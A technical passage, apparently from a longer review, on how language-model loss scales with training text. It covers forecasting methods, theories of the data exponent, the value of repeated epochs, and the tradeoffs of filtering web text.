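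The two formulas give different estimates of how much more text would help. With the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to their own runs, increasing the training text for a 500-billion-parameter model from 10^13 to 10^14 tokens lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats under Hoffmann's formula and about 0.10 nats under Skaling. Skaling predicted their largest runs much better, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously. But those runs used about 10^22 operations, and this model would need about 3,000 times as many even at 10^13 tokens. When they fitted Skaling to the original Chinchilla measurements, k was closer to 1 and its advantage over Hoffmann's formula disappeared.

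### Forecasts made before the run

Most of these tests hold out runs that the researchers have already finished. Publishing the forecast before training starts is a stronger test, because the researchers can't adjust the formula after seeing the result.

Marin predicted the final loss of the largest Delphi run, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, from smaller runs that used 300 times less computation. The forecast was within 0.2%, or about 0.005 nats for a loss a little above 2. The training recipe probably explains much of this accuracy. It adjusts the learning rate to the length of each run, so that small and large models are about equally well tuned, which makes the fitted curve easier to extend.

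*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of the seven largest Delphi runs' loss on a mixed collection of texts. On average, the Marin team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats and a standard fit of Hoffmann's formula by 0.149, although the same small runs were available for both. For a developer who needs to detect a gain of 0.02 to 0.05 nats, the first error is barely small enough and the second is far too large.

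The runs in *ArchSpace* (2026) show a similar pattern. A fitted surface predicted larger runs with an average error of 0.33%, compared with 0.11% to 0.13% on the best runs used in the fit. A careful recipe can evidently keep extrapolation error well below 1%, but here it was still two or three times the error on those fitted runs.

Few extrapolations have been tested at a trillion tokens or more. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports one such test for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. The run took 10^23 operations, or about 10^12 tokens by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Marin registered a forecast loss of 2.252 in advance, and the finished model's loss was lower.

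That run used a tenth as much text as the 10^13-token starting point and a hundredth as much as the 10^14-token one. Like the Delphi forecast, it tested a prediction of the loss for one planned run. Neither test shows how the loss would change if the model were trained on more text but kept the same size.

### Broken power laws and learned extrapolators

In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed replacing the single power law with the broken neural scaling law, a curve made of several power-law segments joined by smooth bends. Each bend adds constants for where it occurs, how sharp it is and how much the slope changes. The formula can fit curves that a single power law can't, including test scores that first get worse and then improve. But runs that stop before a bend give little sign of where it will be, so the extra constants help more with fitting observed results than with extrapolating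 from them.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to do the extrapolation, using the histories of 144 public language-model runs. For a new run, the network takes the test scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, a logistic curve from average loss to score, had an error of 3.56 points even though it was given the true future loss. Broken scaling laws were also given the true future loss and did worse than the network.

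The network also estimates its uncertainty, and its 80% intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time. However, it predicts test scores, not pretraining loss, and it needs data from the first fifth of a run. A developer can use it to check early whether a run is going well, but not to decide how much text to collect before the run starts.

A combination of the two approaches has predicted the loss itself most accurately. In *Meta Models*, a network called TabPFN learned to correct the errors of a Hoffmann-style fit to the smaller Delphi runs. Its average error on the seven largest runs was 0.009 nats, half that of Marin's forecast. Without the fitted formula, its error rose to 0.053. The combined method's error grew with the distance of extrapolation, from about 0.005 nats at 10^21 and 10^22 operations to 0.032 at 10^23.

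### What a fit has in place of a guarantee

Unlike a PAC bound, a fitted curve comes with no guarantee. It normally has one set of constants, though others may fit almost as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much this matters on four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Delphi. They applied the standard fitting procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, the resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, computation grows as the square of the amount of training text, so the estimates of the text needed differed by a factor of about 4 to 12.

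Some of the spread comes from poor fitting, because the standard procedure starts from a coarse grid of guesses and keeps the best answer it finds, even if a better one exists. Better fitting does not always remove the spread. On an artificial set of runs, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75 in their estimates of computation.

Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting a range of forecasts. They count a set of constants as a good fit if its score is within a chosen distance of the best. Their algorithm divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the best score that any point in each box could achieve. It discards boxes that can't contain a good fit and splits the others until it has a provable envelope, a range that contains the forecast of every good fit. For a formula with three constants, each end of the envelope took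 less than a minute to compute. A tight envelope for Hoffmann's formula, which has five constants, still takes too much computation, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search and the true ranges may be wider.

This proof guarantees that no good fit of the formula predicts a loss outside the envelope, but the actual loss can still fall outside if the formula is wrong. In Videau's runs, changing the formula moved the floor by 0.6 nats. The envelope also assumes that each measured loss is exact, though another random seed would have given a slightly different one. And it assumes that the larger run will use the same recipe and the same kind of text, which becomes harder to arrange as good text runs short.

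## Deriving the exponent from the statistics of language

Fitting a curve gives a value for the exponent b but doesn't explain it, so a developer can't tell from the fit alone whether the slope will stay the same with a hundred times as much text. Several theories derive b from statistical properties of the data, and the slope should change where their assumptions about the data fail.

### Learning a list of items

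Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner that can produce power laws with many different exponents. The learner is a lookup table. It stores each item it meets together with the right answer, so it makes a mistake only when an item is new, and it never generalizes from one item to a similar one. If item i comes up with probability p_i, the expected error after n examples is

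Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)^n

Each term is the chance that an item was absent from all n examples and comes up next. The earlier example of a single situation with probability p is one term of this sum.

If there are 1,000 equally common items, the error is 0.999^n, or about e^(−n/1000), an exponential curve. If the list is instead endless and the items have probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, the item at rank r has a probability of about 1/r². The error is then about 0.89/√n, a power law with b = 0.5.

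| Examples seen | Error with 1,000 equally common items | Error with an endless list and probabilities near 1/r² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.89% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.28% |

The learner is the same in both columns, so the shape of the curve comes entirely from the data. On the endless list, the learner picks up the common items quickly, but there are always rarer ones it hasn't seen.

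Frequencies that fall as a power of rank, r^(−z), are common in real data, and the pattern is known as Zipf's law. After n examples, the learner has probably met the items whose probability is well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. The boundary lies at a rank of about n^(1/z). The items beyond any rank R have a total probability proportional to R^(1−z), so the error is proportional to n^(−(z−1)/z), which means that

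b = 1 − 1/z

Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28 would correspond to z = 1.4. If the frequencies fall much faster than a power law, for example exponentially with rank, b is 1. Hutter also considered items whose answers are partly random. For squared loss, the randomness adds a floor and a term that shrinks as 1/n, but leaves b unchanged.

Novikov derives the same two curves from a general model of how people, organizations and machines gain experience. He also shows that three mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so a good fit to a power law is weak evidence for any one explanation.

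### Why word counts are not enough

If the items were words, a developer could find z by counting them, but word frequencies have a z of about 1, and the formula gives b = 0 when z is 1. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured 0.935 on two million tokens of Wikipedia text and 0.944 on two billion tokens of OpenWebText. When z is 1 or less, the frequencies r^(−z) would add up to infinity over an endless list of words, so the list must be finite, and the learner's error must eventually fall exponentially.

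Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law with an exponent of about 0.25 fitted the resulting curve reasonably well, but at larger n the true error fell faster than the fit. A finite list of unequal items gives a sum of many exponential curves, and over a limited range that sum can look like a power law. The same could be true of any learning curve measured over only a few powers of ten.

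Nearly every token in a language model's vocabulary appears many times in a training set of billions of tokens, so whatever the model still has to learn must be something other than words.

### Skills in place of words

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the items are skills, called quanta, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a numbered list. It assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently useful skills first, and that the frequencies at which text requires the skills follow a power law. If a model needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, Hutter's argument also applies here and b = 1 − 1/z, where z is now the exponent of the power law for skills.

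The model also gives an exponent for model size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and that exponent is a = z − 1. The data exponent must then be b = a/(1 + a). Hoffmann's fit has a = 0.34, which implies b = 0.25, a little below the fitted 0.28. The Epoch AI refit of the same data has a = 0.348, which implies b = 0.26, well below the fitted 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

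Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The overall loss fell as predicted, while the loss on each subtask dropped abruptly once there were enough data.

For real text, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* used the Pythia models, whose loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, implying z = 1.083. To estimate z separately, it took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, so that training on tokens in the same group would push the model's parameters in similar directions. The sizes of the groups gave a z of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. A z between 1.04 and 1.44 allows any data exponent b from 0.04 to 0.31, a range that includes both Kaplan's 0.095 and Hoffmann's 0.28, so this test could hardly have failed. The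 0.083 also comes from a fit without a floor on the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that including a floor nearly doubles the exponent.

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are all-or-nothing. When they tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than in one jump.

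### Distance to the nearest example

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) considers a model of fixed size with plenty of data and a model much larger than its dataset, and does not use a list of items.

With a fixed model and plenty of data, only random variation in the sample remains a problem. The variance of the training loss around its true value shrinks as 1/D, and the test loss approaches its limit at the same rate. The exponent is therefore 1 for any data, which Kaplan's formula for N and D together also assumes. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling.

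When the model is much larger than the dataset, the scaling is resolution-limited. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training example is proportional to D^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2^k times as much data. For a network that interpolates roughly linearly between training examples, the loss is proportional to the fourth power of that distance, so b = 4/k. An exponent of 0.28 would then imply a surface with about 14 dimensions.

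The formula held for artificial data of known dimension, but the relationship was less clear for standard image datasets. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that these are not separate regimes. The exponent for the bottleneck, whether that is the amount of data or the model size, depends on the statistics of the data, and the exponent for the other is 1. A developer may therefore measure a steeper slope on a small model with plenty of text than a large model that is short of text will have.

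Barkeshli and colleagues see no obvious smooth surface in sequences of separate tokens, so it is doubtful that this explanation applies to text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both skills and surfaces from one model. The model randomly links neighbouring inputs, and a link means that the same rule predicts both. With few links, the inputs form many separate clusters, which behave like skills. With many links, one cluster dominates and behaves like a smooth surface. At the threshold between the two, the model predicts a data exponent of about 0.5 for typical networks, which is higher than most values for language. Brill tested the model only on artificial data.

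### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues calculate b from two measurable properties of a body of text. Their theory concerns how far back a model can look when it predicts the next token.

Let H_n be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. H_n falls as n grows, because a longer context contains more clues, and it levels off at the loss floor E. The theory assumes that it does so as a power law:

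H_n − E ∝ n^(−γ)

The other property is how strongly tokens n positions apart depend on each other. In a story, for example, "she" appears 20 tokens after a girl's name more often than chance would produce. For each distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues put these departures from chance into a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. They measure the strongest pattern in the table by its largest singular value, which they assume falls as n^(−β).

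A model has to learn such patterns from a finite sample. With D tokens, random variation in the counts is proportional to D^(−1/2), so a pattern at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than about D^(−1/2). The longest distance at which the text reveals anything useful is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

A model that can't use tokens further back than n* has an excess loss of at least H_n* − E, which is proportional to (n*)^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives D^(−γ/(2β)), so

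b = γ/(2β)

The exponent b equals γ/(2β) only if the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If the extra loss from using that context imperfectly shrinks as D^(−c), then b is the smaller of c and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and models that count word sequences to fail to meet this condition, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Architectures that meet it should share b on the same text and differ only in the constant A. This would explain why Hestness and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for two different recurrent networks.

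### Two collections of text

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers on portions of different sizes, using models large enough that only the amount of text limited performance.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, decay of H_n | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
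| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted b = γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured b, smallest five datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured b, all datasets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Text needed to double the useful context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |

The predictions agree well with the measured slopes. A stricter test uses the separate learning curves for each context length n. Under the theory, they should fall on a single curve when D is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ, and they did. The TinyStories curves visibly separated when β was set outside its measured range. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65. This would imply b = 0.25, although the model's overall learning curve was compatible with b = 0.185.

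Counting alone gives β but not H_n, because long contexts rarely repeat. To estimate H_n, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on more and more text until the loss at small n stopped falling, and used that loss as H_n. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A developer would still need one well-trained model to measure γ. For WikiText, the loss had stopped falling at only the first few context lengths, and the estimate of γ is based on three points.

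The predicted exponents are also not directly comparable with Hoffmann's 0.28. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both H_n and the learning curves with straight lines on logarithmic axes, without subtracting a floor, so their b is a slope of the whole loss, like Kaplan's 0.095. Such slopes flatten near the floor, which may partly explain why the measured exponent for TinyStories fell as larger datasets were included in the fit. They expect a departure there for a different reason: the useful context eventually reaches the maximum length the model can read.

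The biggest limitation is scale. In these experiments the useful context was only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models read 100,000 tokens or more. If β stayed at 0.88, extending the useful context from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take about 3,300 times as much text. But β may change, because correlations in WikiText fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used only the short-distance rate. By their formula, the learning curve should bend once the useful context passes that distance, and a developer who had fitted only smaller runs would have no warning.

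### Power laws from data that have none

All these theories except variance-limited scaling trace the exponent to some regularity in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need to contain a power law. They generated sequences by random walks on a network of 8,192 tokens joined by about 50,000 random links. Each next token is picked with equal probability from the current token's neighbours. Nearly all tokens are about equally common, and the dependence between tokens fades exponentially with distance.

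Small two-layer transformers trained on these sequences still had power-law learning curves, with b = 0.749. The mean squared error of the power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential fit. Counting how often each token follows each other token would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D, which falls faster than the transformers' excess loss did, so the exponent here depends on the learner as well as the data.

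This is a problem for the claim that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data, but it is compatible with Cagnetta's theory. On a random walk only the current token matters, so a longer context adds no information, and b should equal c, the exponent for learning to use the context already available. A c of 0.749 would be well above the 0.14 to 0.19 that the theory gives for real text, as its main formula requires.

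Barkeshli and colleagues then trained the same kind of small transformer on data increasingly similar to language: text generated from counts of adjacent word pairs, text written by one-layer and two-layer language models, and real web pages.

| Training data | Estimated floor, nats | Data exponent b | Model-size exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from word-pair counts | 5.40 | 0.547 | 0.977 |
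| Text from a one-layer model | 4.04 | 0.467 | 0.550 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 3.81 | 0.463 | 0.497 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.511 | 0.354 |

The model-size exponent fell steadily as the text became more complex, though part of the last drop comes from a different training setup. The data exponent b stayed near 0.5 throughout. If this held for large models, we could learn little about the structure of language from b, and b would be far above the values of Cagnetta and colleagues.

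Their models, however, read only 50 or 100 tokens at a time, so their floors are high. The refits of the Chinchilla data showed that a higher floor gives a larger exponent, and a larger model would remove much of the loss included in a floor of 3.18 nats. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the Chinchilla data, b varied with model size, as it does in Li and colleagues' formula, ranging from about 0.3 to 0.6 with an average of 0.41.

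### Steps beneath the smooth curve

The theories of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues imply that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many sudden gains. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these gains in more than 110 training runs, using models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters trained on 1 billion to 300 billion tokens. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation text and fitted an S-shaped curve to it. They call the midpoint of this curve the token's learning time.

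Most of a token's improvement came in a short interval, and the same token improved at about the same point in runs with different random seeds. The drops in loss had similar shapes whether they came early or late. Their timing varied, and the number of tokens with a given learning time fell roughly as a power law.

This pattern is enough to make the loss follow a power law. If the number of tokens that a model learns around dataset size D falls as D^(−(b+1)), then the number still to be learned and the excess loss both fall as D^(−b). Wang and colleagues confirmed this in 50 runs of one small model on 1 billion to 35 billion tokens. The measured learning times, combined with a single average shape for the drop, closely reproduced how fast the loss fell.

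Part of that agreement is automatic, because the loss is the average over tokens, so good fits to the tokens must average to a good fit to the loss. The substantive finding is that one shared shape was enough to fit the tokens. The result doesn't explain why learning times follow a power law, and it can't show how many tokens have learning times beyond the largest run. A developer who extends the curve assumes that the unseen part of the distribution continues the trend.

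The learning times did help with choosing data. Wang and colleagues resumed training at step 2,000 with a larger share of samples containing many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. Developers can therefore partly control the slope of a learning curve by choosing the data.

### What the theories keep from learning theory

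Like PAC bounds, most of these theories start from random samples and derive what can be learned from a sample of a given size. The noise level D^(−1/2) in Cagnetta's argument follows the same square-root law that sets the slope of the agnostic bound, and it accounts for the 2 in b = γ/(2β). If γ and β were equal, b would be 0.5, the classical rate. But γ/β is only about 0.37 for TinyStories and 0.28 for WikiText, because H_n falls much more slowly with distance than the correlations do.

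The theories drop the requirement to cover every distribution. Hutter's learner may face any assignment of answers to an infinite list of items. That class has infinite VC dimension, so no number of examples guarantees a low error on all distributions, but Hutter's formula gives the exact expected error for each one. Universal learning and Dziugaite and Roy's theory also take the distribution into account, but they depend on quantities that nobody has measured for web text. Cagnetta and colleagues use two measured decay rates instead.

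These derivations also lack the PAC guarantee. The error bars on b reflect uncertainty in γ and β, not the chance that the theory is wrong. For WikiText, they run from 0.116 to 0.166, so halving the part of the loss that follows the power law would take between 65 and 390 times as much text.

None of the theories gives the constant A or the floor E for a real model, so a developer still has to train some models to estimate them. But whatever A and E are, each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by 10^(−b) times as much as the previous one did. If the last tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.10 nats, the next should lower it by 0.07 nats with the WikiText exponent of 0.141, by 0.05 with Hoffmann's 0.28, and by 0.03 with the 0.511 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured on web pages.

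## Repeated, filtered and finite web text

PAC bounds, fitted learning curves and the theories in the previous section all treat training text as fresh samples from one unchanging source. But developers who train on web text use the same pages several times, discard most of what they collect, add text that other models wrote, and may run out of new pages within a few years.

### Training on the same text again

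An epoch is one pass through the training text. A model that makes R epochs over U distinct tokens reads D = RU tokens in all. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what the later epochs are worth by training more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with an effective amount of data:

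D_eff = U + U·S·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/S))

The constant S, about 15 in the fit, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Each further epoch is worth about 7% less than the one before. Four epochs count as 3.7U tokens instead of 4U, sixteen count as 10.5U, and no number of epochs counts as more than 16U. In the largest test, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Many developers adopted the rule of thumb that four epochs on the same text raise the loss very little compared with training once on new text.

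D_eff never falls as R grows, so the formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more training. Some of the models did get worse, including ones trained for 44 epochs, and the formula predicted losses that were much too low for them. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, ran into the same problem when they fixed the text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on computation. A model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many epochs. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

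The overfitting came largely from the training recipe. Developers usually set weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2. With that change, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats, whereas the best standard model had a loss of 3.75. Combining the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, which assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. It would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best combination that Kim and colleagues trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

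They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a learning curve for each recipe. The exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and the floors (1.89 to 1.96 nats) were nearly the same across recipes, and the better recipes mainly lowered the constant A. If two recipes share a floor and an exponent, the better one saves the same fraction of the text at every scale, so a developer could correct an old curve by changing one number. The evidence is thin, though, because each curve has three constants fitted to only four points, and the largest point used thousands of times fewer tokens than a frontier training set contains.

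### A price for each extra epoch

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting:

L(N, U, R) = E + K·N^(−a) + A·(RU)^(−b) + P·(R−1)·N/U

The penalty grows with extra epochs and with parameters per distinct token. With one epoch the penalty disappears, leaving Hoffmann's formula. This version has one new constant, P, and fitted much better than the effective-data formula, even on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published. A version with four new constants fitted even better.

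Lovelace and colleagues also used each of the competing formulas to choose a model for 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10^19 operations, then trained those models. Hoffmann's formula gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, and the model reached a loss of 3.02 nats. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, for a loss of 2.96 nats. The four-constant version gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, for a loss of 2.88 nats. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, so P depends on the training recipe as well as the text.

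In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (September 2026), Chai and Xiong compared models that repeated their text with models of the same size that read an equal number of fresh tokens. On average, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. This partly supports Liu and Gore's idea that the number of training steps lowers the loss more than the novelty of the text, but the idea holds only for the first few epochs. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

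The extra loss, compared with fresh text, followed one curve for all their models:

extra loss = 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R−1)·N/U

A token is about four bytes of text, so this is roughly 0.056·z^1.07 nats per token. Adding this to the earlier forecast for a model with 500 billion parameters and 10^13 distinct tokens gives a forecast for the case where the developer can't find more text and repeats those tokens.

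| Epochs | Cost of repetition, nats | Gain if all tokens were fresh, published Hoffmann fit | Net gain | Gain if all tokens were fresh, Epoch AI refit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.021 | −0.003 |

With the published constants, training for ten epochs gives about half the gain of ten times as much fresh text. With the refitted constants, it leaves the model slightly worse than training for one. Chai and Xiong's grid stopped at 361 million parameters, so the table extrapolates the penalty to models more than a thousand times larger. The table mainly shows that a small penalty matters at the frontier, because the gain from fresh text is also small there.

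The best number of epochs isn't constant either. With a fixed collection of text, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it barely changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. The rule of four is therefore a reasonable default only for some combinations of model size and amount of text.

An added term can correct a fitted curve for repetition if the developer fits P with the planned weight decay and the planned order of the text. When Chai and Xiong repeated one block of text several times before moving to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or more than 1 nat per token, although each token appeared as often as before. A formula that uses only N, U and R cannot predict this increase, so a different schedule needs a new fit.

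In the PAC setting, repetition violates the assumption that examples are independent, since the first copy of a page completely determines the second. The guarantee still holds if m counts only distinct examples, because it covers every rule in the class, however the learner arrived at it. But then m is the same after ten epochs as after one, so the bound stays the same even if the model improves in between. From the second epoch onwards, the training loss no longer measures performance on unseen text, so developers need held-out text to see whether the model is still improving.

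### Pruning as a way past the power law

Developers can also choose which text to train on. Hutter's lookup-table learner, from the previous section, shows why this might change the learning curve's exponent. As it learns the common items, more of its random examples are repeats, which don't reduce its error. If a filter passed on each item only once, starting with the most common, the error after n examples would be proportional to n^(−(z−1)), where z is now the exponent of the item frequencies. With random examples, it is proportional to n^(−(z−1)/z). For z = 1.4, filtering raises the learning curve's exponent from 0.29 to 0.4, so halving the error takes 5.7 times as many examples instead of 11.

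However, the filter needs a pool of about n^z random examples to find those n items. As the pool grows, the error still falls with an exponent of 0.29. In this simple model, filtering reduces the computation needed but not the amount of raw text.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues argued that pruning could do even better. In their theory, a good enough method of ranking examples turns the power law into an exponential decline. When they pruned the training sets of image classifiers on three datasets, including ImageNet, the error fell faster than a power law. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, found that the usual methods, which score each example and keep the best, fail when they keep less than about 30% of the data, the range where Sorscher and colleagues expected the largest benefit. Neither result concerns language models, and filters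 for web text often keep far less than 30%.

The theorems that limit how fast a worst-case learner can improve also don't apply to pruned data, because they assume independent draws. A pruning method that keeps an example because it differs from the ones already chosen makes the examples depend on each other.

### Better text or better models

The choice of text has mattered a great deal for language models, at least at small scale. In a post on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast website, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative open training recipe (from GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and a public text collection (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations, choosing the best split between parameters and tokens each time.

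Loss on one collection can't be compared with loss on another, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the computation needed to match the 2019 text's score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model recipe reduced computation by a factor of 3.7. These reductions are equivalent to factors of 1.51 per year from data and 1.24 per year from models.

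At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are only enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, less text than the original OpenWebText. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. They also point out that much research on model design aimed to make very large runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

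The choice of benchmark also affects how datasets rank. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a programming test might well have ranked the two collections differently. The result is best read as a measurement for one size of model and one kind of test.

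A developer who changes text collections has to fit a new learning curve, but Patel and Han's experiment suggests that this may take less work than it might seem. Across their 49 combinations of text and model recipe, the sum of one effect for the text and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer who changes both can probably measure the two effects separately, without training every combination, though Patel and Han ran each combination only once.

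### Does heavy filtering cost more than it gains?

Patel and Han add that a developer who filters aggressively will have to train for dozens of epochs, and that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. The number of epochs is easy to estimate. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered version of the public web archive Common Crawl, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. The largest pretraining runs use about 5×10^26 operations, according to an estimate cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run processes 41 trillion tokens, or 11 epochs of DCLM-Baseline. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio Mohri and colleagues take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, it processes 220 trillion tokens, or 59 epochs.

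To test the second half in the same work, Mohri and colleagues drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Version of the sample | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| No filter | 100% |
| Pages with common English words | 50.4% |
| Pages without much internal repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar filters | 13% |
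| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on each version until the loss stopped improving or their computing budget ran out, then measured the loss on three cleaner collections. For a model with 15 million parameters, raw text never worked as well as mildly filtered text, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave a lower loss than text from any of the five filters. Large models also gained from extra documents whose words were shuffled into random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear in the same document.

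Raw Common Crawl needed much more training to overtake RefinedWeb as the sample grew. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch of the raw sample at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion, and ten at 10 billion. Extending the trend to the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times as many as the largest current runs use. Patel and Han's claim is therefore right about the direction but doesn't mean that developers should stop filtering now.

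A moderate filter is probably the better choice at present. Keeping 13% of the archive, as RefinedWeb did, would leave about 31 trillion tokens, which the run in the example would go through 1.3 times at the lower ratio and seven times at the higher one. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) directly compares two quality thresholds. Training on the best 1% of documents gave a lower loss early on, but by 30 billion tokens the loss was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the larger set just below them in quality.

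These results undermine a simple learning curve in D because the best filter changes with the scale of the run. A developer who picks a filter using small models and extends the curve to a large model will forecast loss for the wrong filter, even if the fit is perfect. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this change with a formula that weights each kind of text by quality and reduces its value with repetition, by an amount that depends on scale. The formula predicted the loss for unseen mixtures with an average error of 0.15%, in runs of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. For a loss of 2 nats, that is 0.003 nats, small enough to detect the gains discussed earlier. But the weights come from training runs on each kind of text, so a new source or filter still needs new runs.

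Duplicates also bias pilot experiments. If a page in a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token archive has one copy elsewhere in the archive, the chance that the copy is also in the sample is only about 1 in 360,000. The small sample therefore has almost no duplicate pages, while the full archive has all of them. A curve fitted to small samples will be too optimistic about the full archive unless the developer first removes duplicates and counts only the remaining tokens.

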